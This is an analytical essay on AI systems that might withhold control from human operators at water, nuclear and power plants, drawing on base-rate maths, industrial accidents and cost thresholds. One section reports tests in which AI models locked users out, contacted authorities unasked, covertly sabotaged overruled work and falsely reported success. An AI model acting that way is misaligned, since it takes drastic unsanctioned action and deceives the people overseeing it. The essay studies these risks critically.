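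The same reasoning would be less reliable in a control room. An operator facing a failure for the first time may look up basic procedures and then issue many commands in quick succession, as the suspicious administrator did. A work order could serve as the assignment record for planned maintenance, but there is none when a pipe bursts. The plan for human review is also weak. Valente and Zalewski expect people to review only a tiny share of containments, those where the system is highly confident of malicious intent. The doubtful cases, where the system is most likely to be wrong, would get less human attention.

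### The base-rate sum

The value of an alarm depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of malicious acts among all those the system judges. Suppose one operator session in 100,000 is malicious, and a system detects 99% of malicious sessions and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. These figures are invented, but the error rates are low by the standards of the studies above.

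In ten million sessions there are 100 malicious ones, and the system catches 99 of them. There are also 9,999,900 honest sessions, of which it flags 99,999. Of the 100,098 alarms, 99 are genuine, or about 1 in 1,000. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*:

Share of alarms that are genuine = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When Kong and colleagues tested their system on the CERT r4.2 insider-threat dataset, about 95% of its alarms were genuine, but roughly one session in five in their data was malicious. If only one session in 100,000 were malicious, and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, only about 1 alarm in 970 would be genuine.

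A waterworks with ten operator sessions a day has 3,650 a year. At these rates, it would get a false alarm about every ten days and a malicious session about once in 27 years. Staff would learn to assume that alarms are false. The plant could never measure the detection rate from its own records, because it would have almost no real attacks to count. It would have to rely on staged attacks, which may not resemble real ones.

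Some improvements help much more than others:

| Change to the example | Alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 1,011 |
| Detection rises from 99% to 100% | 1 in 1,001 |
| False alarms fall from 1% to 0.1% | 1 in 102 |
| False alarms fall from 1% to 0.01% | 1 in 11 |
| A second, independent test with the same error rates must agree | 1 in 11 |
| The system judges only requests of which 1 in 1,000 is malicious | 1 in 11 |

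Because the system already catches nearly every attack, reducing false alarms would help much more than improving detection. A second test could reduce them while missing few additional attacks, provided the two tests fail independently, a condition that also applies to layered limits on commands. Calling the operator, checking the work order or testing the water by hand is more independent of the first test than having a second model read the same log. The challenges in *Beyond Zero* are useful for the same reason.

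The last row may be the most practical. A plant could reserve the system for the rare, dangerous requests that already require a second signature. A larger share of those requests should be malicious, although nobody knows whether it is as high as 1 in 1,000. If it is, ten out of 11 alarms would still be false.

An alarm that is right one time in 1,000 has still raised the probability of malice a hundredfold, which might justify a quick look at the dosing screen. But *p*, the probability that the person means harm, is only about 0.1% after this alarm, so an intent gate with its threshold *t* at 50% would not withhold control. A gate that withheld control after every alarm would need *t* at 0.1% or lower, and its designers would be accepting about 1,000 wrongful refusals for each attack they stopped. They might defend that if the refusals were harmless and the attack could kill thousands,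 but they should make the choice openly.

The calculation also holds only if attackers behave as they did in the tests. An insider who knows how the gate works can avoid the behavior it flags, which lowers the detection rate without reducing false alarms.

### What models do when they suspect their users

The studies above tested models that had instructions to look for insiders. Language models sometimes act on suspicions that nobody asked them to form. Anthropic reported an example in May 2025 in the system card for its Claude Opus 4 model, a document describing the company's tests. Testers put the model in scenarios where users were doing something egregiously wrong, gave it access to a command line and told it something like "take initiative" or "act boldly". It frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems and sending bulk emails to the media and law enforcement.

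In one test, the model was an assistant at a simulated drug company. While answering a simple, loosely related question, it found evidence that executives planned to hide serious side effects from regulators. It emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and copied in a news organisation before the user could intervene. Anthropic considered this kind of intervention perhaps appropriate in principle but warned that it could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. Operators' screens often show incomplete or misleading information during an incident.

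Anthropic gave no rate for lockouts, but it ran a classifier over 414 automated test conversations to look for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. It found 58 for Claude Opus 4 and 36 to 45 for each of three other Claude models. These counts include many kinds of action, and the prompts were designed to provoke trouble, so they don't measure how often a model would lock out an operator in normal use.

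Later models from several companies still override people in tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory where managers had overruled the model's ethical objections to an experiment. Each model went through the scenario 20 times, and every model blocked or altered the work without permission in at least two runs. Most told the team what they had done, but Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid it in 11. In one run it replaced a file so that the experiment would have no effect, reported that the job had completed successfully, and admitted the change only when the project leader asked detailed questions.

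An AI plant controller that behaved this way could show the operator the new setpoint while still dosing at the old one. That would be worse than an open refusal, because the operator would have no reason to call for help or use the manual controls.

Another scenario tested suspicion of the user more directly, and GPT-5.5 behaved differently across versions of it. A fictional company founder was closing his business, and a file on his laptop recorded a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, the model sent investors the misleading figures he wanted and later removed the payment from the file, but refused to forge board minutes. In a second, it refused to send the figures. In a third, it sent them, found stronger evidence of fraud, and passed information from the laptop to the company's lawyer. It then warned the investors, even though the founder had told it to stop taking actions.

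Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for bad behaviour and caution that 20 runs are too few to rank the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output included a remark that the situation might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs, so the model could behave differently in real use. Still, the runs show that current models can form a suspicion and act on it without being told to judge the user.

An AI controller built on such a model could therefore start withholding control based on operators' inferred intent, even if nobody designed it to. Nobody would have chosen how much suspicion should trigger this, and the controller's response would be inconsistent. Denying it permission to change accounts would prevent it from locking operators out, but it could still fail to carry out a command without reporting the failure. The plant would therefore also need sensors that the AI doesn't control to measure what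 the equipment is doing.

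## How legitimate operators get locked out

The base-rate calculation assumed that false alarms were spread evenly across honest operators. In a real plant they would cluster, because events such as emergencies, sensor failures and attacks make an operator's behaviour look hostile just when the plant most needs an operator. A gate can lock out a legitimate operator while working as designed, as the cockpit lock on the Germanwings flight did when it kept the captain out.

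### Emergencies that look like sabotage

On 12 March 2011, the day after an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, staff were using a fire engine to pump fresh water into the Unit 1 reactor, and the supply was running out. *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance*, published by the plant's owner, TEPCO, gives the sequence of decisions that followed.

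| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | The site superintendent orders preparations for pumping in seawater, and TEPCO's president approves |
| 14:54 | The superintendent orders the switch to seawater |
| 15:36 | An explosion in the reactor building damages the hoses |
| 18:05 | Word arrives that the industry minister has ordered the injection under the law |
| 19:04 | Seawater injection begins |
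| 19:25 | TEPCO's liaison at the prime minister's office reports that the office has not yet approved it; head office and the station agree to suspend it |
| Afterwards | The superintendent keeps the seawater flowing |

The superintendent, Masao Yoshida, had concluded that injecting the water was the most important step in preventing a worse accident. To a system with access only to the commands and the orders, he would have looked like a saboteur. He was injecting corrosive salt water into a reactor, which no normal procedure calls for, after his station had agreed to stop.

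The order to stop was also much weaker than it looked. Head office assumed the prime minister and his staff were still debating the matter, and the liaison expected to negotiate a short pause. But a minister had ordered the injection 80 minutes earlier. The people giving the instructions had not settled which one counted, and an intent gate that treated disobedience as evidence of hostility would have had to determine that first.

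No gate in the control software could have stopped Yoshida, because the water came from a fire engine. At a plant where the only working pump took its commands from an AI controller, he would have had to persuade the controller. The case shows that defiance of orders can be most misleading as evidence of hostility when a wrong refusal would be most dangerous. It doesn't show that people who defy orders usually have good reasons, so it might still be reasonable for a gate to treat defiance as weak evidence of hostility.

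People made a similar mistake about Yoshida's staff, with far more time to think. The Asahi Shimbun, a major Japanese newspaper, used a transcript of a confidential government interview with him to report that hundreds of workers had fled the plant in violation of his order to stay within its compound. It retracted the story in September 2014. The Japan Times (2014) reported that an outside committee found the order had been vague and had not reached the workers clearly, so the paper should not have written that they "violated" it. An AI system reading the same instruction during the accident could easily have made the same error and marked hundreds of people as insubordinate.

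### Permission to depart from the licence

US nuclear rules allow for decisions like Yoshida's. Section 50.54(x) of title 10, as it appears in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lets a plant depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications if:

1. there is an emergency;
2. the plant needs to act immediately to protect public health and safety;
3. no action within the rules that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent; and
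4. the action is reasonable.

At an operating reactor, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. None of the conditions concerns that operator's motives.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed the rule because its regulations had allowed no departures under any circumstances. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, for example, staff needed to isolate the accumulators, tanks of emergency cooling water pressurised with nitrogen, to keep nitrogen out of the reactor core (NRC, 1982). The technical specifications prohibited this while the cooling system was at substantial pressure, because nobody had foreseen the need when the plant got its licence. The commission added that several failures at once can make emergency procedures contradict one another or become irrelevant.

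An AI controller that learned proper conduct from the procedures would have the same gaps. Worse, if the operator departed from the procedures, it would count that as evidence against the operator.

The commission also considered requiring its own staff to agree before a plant departed from its licence, but decided against it. This would have shifted the burden of safety from the plant to the regulator, and whichever officials were on site might not have been qualified to judge. An intent gate would create much the same requirement, except that software, rather than officials, would have to agree.

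The rule does give a hostile senior operator an excuse. Most of the protection against that comes afterwards. The plant must notify the commission, which reviews the departure and can take enforcement action if it was unreasonable in the circumstances, but a review can't undo a meltdown. The nuclear industry can accept this risk more easily than most because it screens its operators heavily in advance. A small waterworks that copied the rule without the screening would get less protection.

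eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, from a newer set of US reactor rules, repeats the emergency power almost word for word. The same section covers load following, in which a reactor adjusts its output to changing demand. A plant may do this only if a protection system, an automated control system or an operator can immediately refuse any demand that could threaten safety. US rules therefore already let a machine refuse a command at a nuclear plant, but the grounds are the condition of the plant.

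### One faulty sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high. As first delivered, MCAS could act on readings from a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one for the whole flight. An earlier repair had left it miscalibrated, and nobody had noticed.

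After take-off from Jakarta, MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down, and the pilots raised it again with their trim switches. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. In one six-minute stretch it did so more than 20 times, and the crew did not fully counter the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off the same software on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes both sequences based on preliminary findings.

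The MCAS accidents show how automation can work against people who are right, although they were not lockouts of the kind an intent gate would impose, because MCAS had no model of the pilots' intentions. It did not use the pilots' corrections as evidence that the sensor was wrong. When they released the trim switch, the software reset and could activate again.

On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. The captain moved two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim motor, and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight and landed. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the same switches, which also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, but the aircraft was already trimmed so far nose-down that they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was working again about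 half a minute before impact. Five seconds after the pilots' last brief trim inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

An override at a plant can fail in the same way if it removes the operator's tools along with the automation. Suppose the only way to turn off an intent gate is to turn off the AI controller that contains it. An operator who does so must dose a whole city's water by hand.

A single bad reading can also make a gate very confident that an operator is hostile. In a hypothetical example, a broken probe at a water plant shows strongly alkaline water when the water is acidic. The operator tests a sample by hand, sees the problem and raises the dose of lye. The gate registers three suspicious facts: the operator is adding lye to alkaline water, ignoring a pH alarm and overriding the recommended dose. Suppose each fact would multiply the odds of hostility by 50, and the odds start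 at about 1 in 100,000.

| How the gate treats the three facts | Odds multiplied by | Resulting probability of hostility |
|---|---|---|
| As independent evidence | 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 | About 56% |
| As three results of one pH reading | 50 | About 0.05% |

At a 50% threshold, only the first gate locks the operator out. Even the second gate's estimate of the risk is too high, because it leaves out the chance that the probe is broken.

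FAA (2020) describes the changes to the aircraft that the US aviation regulator required after the accidents. Most of the faults it lists have a counterpart in an intent gate.

| Fault in the 737 MAX | Change | Counterpart in an intent gate |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor could set off MCAS | The software uses both sensors | One probe makes an honest command look hostile |
| MCAS could act repeatedly | It may act once for each high reading | The gate refuses every new attempt to fix the problem |
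| Repeated commands could exceed what the pilots could counter with the control column | A limit leaves the pilots enough control of pitch | Separate refusals add up to a lockout |
| A warning that the sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | The warning works on every 737 MAX | The operator can't see which reading made the gate suspicious |

Boeing had also optimistically assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted push on the nose, counter it at once and follow the standard procedure. It tested this by moving the tail in a simulator, but didn't simulate the sensor failure behind the movement. The test pilots therefore didn't face the shaking control column and the airspeed and altitude warnings that came with the real fault. NTSB's *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302* recommends that safety assessments consider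 the effect of all the alerts a crew might receive.

Designers of an intent gate could make the same mistake by testing it in quiet conditions, with an operator who calmly phones a supervisor after each refusal. A fair test would wrongly lock out an operator while alarms are sounding, readings disagree and the supervisor's phone is busy.

### Turning the gate against the defenders

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional power companies in Ukraine and cut electricity to about 225,000 customers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) reports that the three attacks came within 30 minutes of each other. It relies on interviews with staff because the US team could not examine the technical evidence itself. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes how the operators lost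 control of their workstations and could not log back in. The attackers also damaged equipment to slow the recovery.

Crews restored the power by hand, within six hours in most places. Two of the investigators credit this largely to operators who still knew how to run the grid manually. Lee and Conway, in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*, caution against calling it a defensive success, because the companies went without their automation for almost a year. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the blackout's impact as low nationally, but probably high or critical for the companies.

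The attack provides some support for automated checks. Sobczak and Behr point out that the computers had no way to check why so many users were logging in at once from unusual addresses. Speed is another argument for such checks. By 2016, according to Lee and Conway, the attackers had software that did in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes the year before. A supervisor can't review commands that quickly. But a rule limiting how many circuit breakers may open in a minute would act just as fast as an automated check on operators, and it would work whether or not the operator was honest.

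Suppose one of the companies had been running an intent gate when commands from the operators' accounts began opening breakers at dozens of substations. The gate would correctly detect that someone hostile was using the accounts and lock them. This might stop the attack if the intruders had no other way in, but it would also leave the real operators unable to close the breakers, delaying recovery as the attackers intended.

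If suspicious conduct is enough to get an account locked, a less skilled intruder might leave the breakers alone and make honest staff look hostile instead. The gate would then lock those staff out, and the records would implicate them. In Flynt's simulated company, eight of ten language models suspected the employee whose account an insider had stolen, which suggests that this could work against current models.

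Honest operators may also behave like attackers while defending against an attack. Lee and Conway note that a utility might legitimately cut power to a line or reduce a generator's output when it detects tampering, just as some utilities cut power to prevent wildfires. A defender who blacks out a district to save its equipment opens the same breakers as an attacker who does it to cause harm, so the two actions look the same in the log.

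CISA advises companies to plan on the assumption that their control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process." A plant with an intent gate has to make the same assumption about the gate. Manual recovery worked in Ukraine because crews could operate the equipment without the compromised computers. It would have been much harder if those computers had also controlled the locks on the substation doors.

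### Losing a whole shift

Many plants keep spare operators so that one person's absence doesn't matter. That works only if the reasons for losing each operator are mostly unrelated.

When operators share an account, locking it because of one person's conduct would lock out everyone who uses it, including the incoming shift.

Giving operators separate accounts may do little to prevent a full lockout if the gate's errors share a cause. Suppose a plant has four operators on duty and the gate wrongly locks out each of them on 1% of shifts. If the errors are independent, it locks out all four on one shift in 100 million. But if the errors have a common cause, such as a burst main that forces everyone to do unusual things, the figure could be close to one shift in 100. Bringing in a relief operator doesn't solve this, because they have to continue the same repair, which could trigger the same error.

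Errors can also spread between plants that share only a supplier. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromise anywhere in an AI system's supply chain, including its data, model and updates, can create a shared risk for otherwise independent organisations. A faulty update can have a similar effect without an attacker. When Orange County's water plant overfed fluoride in 2017, the city of Durham was able to send water. If both utilities had bought the same gate and received the same bad update that morning, they might have been unable to help each other.

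Using different models at different plants would reduce this risk but not remove it, because models trained on similar data may misread the same unusual event. It would also require more training and maintenance.

### Who would be flagged most

An average false alarm rate can hide large differences between groups of staff. At a hypothetical plant, operators sometimes take a filter out of automatic control, mostly at night, when demand is low and maintenance is easier. The plant's gate flags anything operators do on fewer than 5% of shifts.

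| Group | Shifts in the records | Shifts with the manual filter change | Share of the group's shifts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day crews | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Night crews | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 29 | 2.9% |

The night crews work a tenth of the shifts but get more than two thirds of the alarms, even though their work is routine. A manager who saw only the bottom row might think the gate was performing well. Training the gate separately on night shifts would fix the problem in this example, since 20% is well above the limit.

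The gate has little past behaviour to judge new staff by. Suppose it flags anything an operator has never done before, and a certain valve change comes up on one shift in 50. After ten shifts, the chance that a new operator has not yet made it is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. After 200 shifts it is about 2%. The gate would therefore flag newcomers for doing ordinary things for the first time. Comparing them with experienced colleagues would help, but beginners would still stand out because they are slower, look up more procedures and correct more of their own mistakes.

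Contractors may never build up a long record at any one plant. They also tend to come when something is broken, with unfamiliar laptops and broad temporary permissions, so their normal work resembles an intrusion. The Maroochy attacker had worked for a contractor, which a designer could cite as evidence of risk, but one case doesn't show how often contractors turn hostile. The extra suspicion would fall mostly on those who do honest work.

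A mistaken lockout would also hurt night operators and contractors more. A day operator can ask the engineer in the next room to vouch for an unusual command, but a night operator may be alone. A false accusation could end a contractor's assignment, while an employee with 20 years' service would probably keep their job. If managers then held the lockout against the person, it could make another lockout more likely.

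A plant could look for such differences by counting false alarms separately for each crew and type of worker. Small plants would struggle to do this reliably. A waterworks with four night operators and one lockout a year would need years to tell a biased gate from chance.

### How staff would adapt

People change their behaviour once they know that a machine is judging it. The rule change after Three Mile Island provides some evidence. When the NRC proposed the change, it said that plants had been reluctant to take emergency actions that their licences restricted. Those plants were responding to written rules that operators could read. An AI system that judges operators by a changing and partly hidden standard could make them even more cautious.

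Suppose a night operator gets locked out for taking a filter out of automatic control. Colleagues hear about it and start leaving filters in automatic even when a manual adjustment would produce better water. The water gets slightly worse and operators get less practice at working by hand, but the system appears to have improved because the gate's false alarm rate has fallen.

This caution could also make the gate treat the manual adjustment as stronger evidence of hostility. Suppose honest and hostile operators each made the adjustment on one shift in 100, so that seeing it did not change the odds that an operator was hostile. If honest operators then cut back to one shift in 1,000 and hostile operators did not, the adjustment would multiply those odds by ten under Bayes' rule. If the gate keeps learning from the plant's records, the next honest operator who needs to make the adjustment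 is more likely to lose control than the first one was.

Others would look for ways around the gate. CISA tells plants to provide temporary access on time, partly to prevent "shadow IT", equipment and software that staff use without approval. An engineer who was once locked out during an emergency might keep a spare password, leave a remote connection open or wire in a switch that bypasses the controller. Each would be understandable, and perhaps even sensible from the engineer's point of view.

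But an unofficial route in lacks the checks on the official one, and a hostile insider can use it too. The former employee at Post Rock needed only a login that nobody had removed. Work done through an unofficial route also goes unrecorded, so investigators may not be able to reconstruct an accident, and the gate gets even less data on what operators do in emergencies. Strict discipline might reduce the use of these routes, though staff would have good reason to resist if the official route had already failed them.

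### What a lockout costs in different sectors

The harm from a wrongful lockout depends on whether the plant needs the operator before access returns. If urgent needs arise at random, *r* times an hour on average, the chance of at least one during a lockout of *T* hours is 1 − e^(−*rT*). If a plant normally needs urgent human action once every 500 hours, the chance during a one-hour lockout is about 0.2%. During an incident in which the need arises once an hour, the chance rises to 63%. A trial in calm conditions would therefore greatly understate the risk of a lockout during an incident.

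What happens next depends on the process.

| Process | If nobody can command it | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical process with a safe shutdown | Production stops and the plant may lose the batch | An independent safety system stops the process |
| Nuclear reactor | The chain reaction can stop, but the fuel still needs cooling | Emergency cooling, if it works |
| Water supply | Storage tanks drain, pressure falls and contamination can enter the pipes | Stored water, hand valves, a neighbouring utility |
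| Power grid | Faults go uncorrected and customers may lose power | Crews who can work the substations by hand |

A lockout is easiest to tolerate at a chemical plant that can stop safely. Other plants run reactions that keep generating heat after the feed stops and need active cooling. A nuclear reactor also needs cooling after it stops. The federal rule on accident insurance lists long-term cooling alongside shutdown among the steps that may be necessary to make a damaged reactor safe.

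Water and electricity systems can't be shut off harmlessly, because the service itself protects people. A water utility that stops pumping to avoid sending out bad water may leave firefighters without pressure. Locking an operator out of the grid can be harmless for hours, then prevent them from rerouting power when a line fails. The danger also depends on conditions outside the plant. The Ukrainian blackout came on an unusually mild December day, in a country where hospitals routinely kept backup generators, according to Sobczak and Behr. The same six hours without power could have been much more dangerous in normal winter weather.

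These differences weaken the case for locking out suspected operators where sabotage is most frightening. At a waterworks or a grid control centre, a saboteur could hurt many people, but so could locking out an honest operator. A system that controls operators' access there would need a much lower rate of false lockouts than one at a chemical plant with a reliable safe shutdown, and it would have to achieve that rate during storms, equipment failures and attacks.

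## Responses short of a lockout

An AI system that distrusts an operator has options besides obeying them or locking them out. This table lists eight, roughly from mildest to most forceful.

| Response | Cost to an honest operator | What it denies a hostile one |
|---|---|---|
| Record the command | Almost nothing | Anonymity, if the account has only one user |
| Ask for a reason | A few seconds, and a distraction during an alarm | Acting without an explanation that others can check |
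| Delay the command | The wait, which may be dangerous if the process is changing quickly | Surprise |
| Alert another human | An interruption and perhaps some embarrassment | Acting unobserved |
| Require dual approval | No action until a second person is available | Acting alone |
| Refuse the command but leave manual controls live | A walk to the pump and less precise control | Control through the software |
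| Move the process to a safe state | Lost production or lost service | Control of the process, though stopping it may be the attacker's aim |
| Lock the operator out | Every command, including the one that would fix the problem | Everything they could do through that account |

The order can change from plant to plant. At a waterworks, stopping the process may do more harm than locking one account when a colleague is at the next desk. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on interrupting AI agents, describes halting a process plant as gradual and complex. It also points out that a US workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant. The Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. An AI controller that could stop the process on suspicion would have more power than the inspector.

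A delay is useful only if somebody uses the time to check. At Oldsmar, a ten-minute hold on the new setpoint would have done little harm, because the water needed at least a day to reach customers. But the same hold on a command to stop a pump could be disastrous.

An AI system that refuses a command in software but leaves the manual controls working stops a remote intruder, who can't reach the pump. It only slows an insider on site. Some states already favour keeping manual control available in water systems. Wisconsin's rules require that automatic chemical feeders be able to revert to manual control when necessary, and Connecticut recommends a manual override.

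### When blocking a command pays

Let *p* be the probability of malice, *H* the harm if a hostile command runs, and *C* the harm if the plant blocks an honest one. Letting the command run has an expected harm of *pH*. Blocking it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking therefore pays when:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Rearranging gives:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

The right-hand side is the threshold *t* that an intent gate should use if it can only block or allow. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Elkan recommends training the model on the data as they are, then applying the costs to its probability estimates. A plant that did this could change *C* and *H* without retraining the model, and its staff could see whether a refusal came from a high *p* or a low *t*.

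Suppose an operator makes a routine dose change. Wrongly refusing it would cause 1 unit of harm, while allowing a hostile change would cause 1,000. The threshold for refusing is then 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.001. In the earlier base-rate example, an alarm raised *p* to 1 in 1,011, just below that threshold. A slightly better detector would justify refusing the command, even though nearly all refusals would affect honest operators. That is acceptable only if an attack is a thousand times as harmful as a wrongful refusal.

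Suppose the operator wants to bypass a filter to keep up water pressure during a large fire. Blocking an honest command could do as much harm as carrying out a hostile one, so *C* equals *H* and the threshold is 0.5. Even with an estimated 10% chance of malice, the AI system should let the command through.

### Why a phone call needs less evidence than a lockout

The formula compares blocking with doing nothing. Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient and sending them home, but they can also order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how Pauker and Kassirer's model includes this option by using two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor rules the disease out below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between.

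A plant's easiest test is often a phone call. In this invented example, *H* is 1,000, and each response prevents a different share of the harm.

| Response | Cost to an honest operator | Harm prevented if the operator is hostile | Best choice when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 0 | 0 | Below 0.01% |
| Call the operator and a colleague | 0.05 | 500 | 0.01% to 0.32% |
| Refuse the command | 1 | 800 | 0.32% to 33% |
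| Lock the operator out | 100 | 1,000 | Above 33% |

Each range begins at the value of *p* where a response becomes better than the next milder one. A lockout prevents 200 more units of harm than a refusal but does 99 more units of harm to an honest operator, so it is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 99 ÷ (99 + 200), or about 33%. A designer who compared a lockout only with doing nothing would set the threshold at 9%, which is far too low.

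An alarm that puts *p* at 0.1% justifies the call but nothing stronger. Suppose one honest operator in 50 fails to give a satisfactory explanation during the call, compared with half of hostile ones. An unsatisfactory explanation then multiplies the odds by 25 and raises *p* to about 2.4%, which is high enough to justify refusing the command but far too low to justify a lockout. A satisfactory explanation only halves *p*, because half of hostile operators can give one.

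### How uncertain the costs are

A plant's estimates of *C* and *H* could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. For the routine dose change, *C* would then lie between 0.1 and 10 and *H* between 100 and 10,000, which puts the threshold anywhere from 0.001% to 9%. That range is too wide to decide how to respond to an alarm at 0.1%. The formula is more useful for ruling out a lockout in an emergency or showing that an easy check is worthwhile.

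*H* should include only the harm that the plant's other safeguards would fail to prevent. If limits on commands and downstream alarms cut the expected harm of a hostile dose change from 1,000 to 10, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 9%. Designers who base *H* on the poisoning of a whole city will set the threshold much too low for a command that can't cause it.

*C* can be hard to see until a block is in use. A hospital trial tested a nearly absolute block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the second drug after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% under standard practice, according to Penn Medicine. But a review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients with unusual cases had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. None came to harm as a result.

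The harm from a wrong decision also changes with conditions. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes cases in which probabilities and utilities are independent from cases in which they are not. In a control room they are often dependent, because an emergency makes an operator look more suspicious and a wrongful refusal more harmful. If the correct threshold for blocking were 0.5, a gate that kept the routine threshold of 0.001 would be set 500 times too low.

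### Robots that refuse and say why

Robotics researchers have built machines that refuse commands without judging the speaker's motives. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that a robot should check before accepting a command:

1. Knowledge: does it know how to do the task?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to?
3. Priority and timing: can it do the task now?
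4. Social role: does its relationship to the speaker oblige it to obey?
5. Permissibility: would the action violate a norm?

One robot's software lets a supervisor give ordinary orders and reserves others for an administrator, much like role-based access. The robot may refuse any order that could harm a person or itself. In a demonstration, a small humanoid robot standing near the edge of a table refused an order to walk forward because its sensors found no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, it replied that this was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and the robot walked off the table into their arms.

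A plant could copy two parts of this. The refusal included a fact that the person could check, and the person could change the answer by supplying information. For example, if a system refused to give a dose because of a pH reading, the operator could reply that the probe is broken.

But the robot had no way to check the promise. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, Briggs and Scheutz acknowledged that a malicious person could have tricked it into falling. They also warned that a disgruntled employee might trick an industrial robot into causing damage and make it look like a malfunction. A plant should therefore verify an operator's explanation, for instance by having a colleague test a second sample.

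The harm rule is also too broad for a treatment plant. Almost any chemical dose could hurt someone, so a controller that followed the rule would refuse nearly everything. The controller needs the limits and thresholds already described, which depend on how likely and how severe the harm is.

None of the five conditions concerns whether the speaker means harm. Scheutz later wrote, in The Conversation's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, that robots would need to consider people's intentions as well as outcomes, for example when a child pretends to play catch so that a ball flies out of a window. Yet an objection can be useful even when the robot doesn't know the speaker's intent. Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, note that if someone orders a robot off a cliff by mistake, the objection alerts them, and if they meant it, the refusal may still protect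 the robot's owners.

People respond to a machine's objections. Scientific American describes an experiment in which participants told a robot to knock down a tower of cans that it had apparently just built. When the robot obeyed at once, every participant had the tower knocked down. When it protested, eventually kneeling and making sobbing noises, 12 of 23 left the tower standing. The command was harmless, so a machine can also talk people out of something they are entitled to do. An operator who gave up on a necessary dose change because the controller sounded upset would be worse off than one who received a plain reading.

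The wording of a refusal matters too. Briggs and colleagues showed 58 people videos of a robot declining improper requests. The robot became clearly less likeable when it rebuked someone for asking for a hint in a board game, a minor offence. A mild response to looking in someone else's wallet, a serious offence, caused no comparable drop. They suggest that a robot that is uncertain about a violation may need to soften its response or ask a clarifying question. For a plant, "this dose does not match the pH reading" is a better message than an accusation, particularly when *p* is 0.1%.

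### Systems that check commands or call for help

An AI system can't give a sound reason for refusing a command if it doesn't know the state of the plant. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested four language models on 15 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same command, such as setting a machine's speed to 100 revolutions per minute, but in one case a condition such as a person blocking a safety light beam made the command unsafe. Without the machine's readings, no model could reliably tell the cases apart, and one model approved every command while another refused them all.

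When given the readings and the safety rules, the models got both answers right in 13, 11, four and zero of the 15 pairs. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15 right, although those rules also defined the correct answers. Taukoor and colleagues recommend letting the interface defer a decision and pass it to a safety check that has the missing information. They also warn that detecting a claim of approval doesn't prove that anyone gave approval.

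Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested automatic checks on commands at a working air-handling plant in South Korea. Their AI agents could change setpoints only through a layer of fixed checks on the permitted equipment, the value, and the size and rate of the change. The agents reached their target in 12 of 14 live runs. The layer recorded every command, accepted or refused. It also checked whether a person had recently sent the plant a command, so that human activity restricted the AI, whereas an intent gate would let the AI restrict people. The trial was small, and it tested refusals of an AI's commands. A tired operator may respond worse to a refusal than an AI does.

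Passing a decision to a person works only if the AI knows when it needs help. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a rule similar to the one for blocking: an agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 minus the ratio of the loss from asking to the loss from an error. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as a phone call, the agent should be at least 99.9% sure before it acts alone.

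Researchers tested eight language models on decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Some models usually acted even when their chance of being right was little more than 50%, while others usually escalated even when it was over 90%. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of model-condition combinations. After further training on worked cost calculations, one small model decided almost perfectly when the prompt gave its likely accuracy, but correctly only about 84% of the time when it didn't. An AI controlling a plant would not have that figure in a new emergency.

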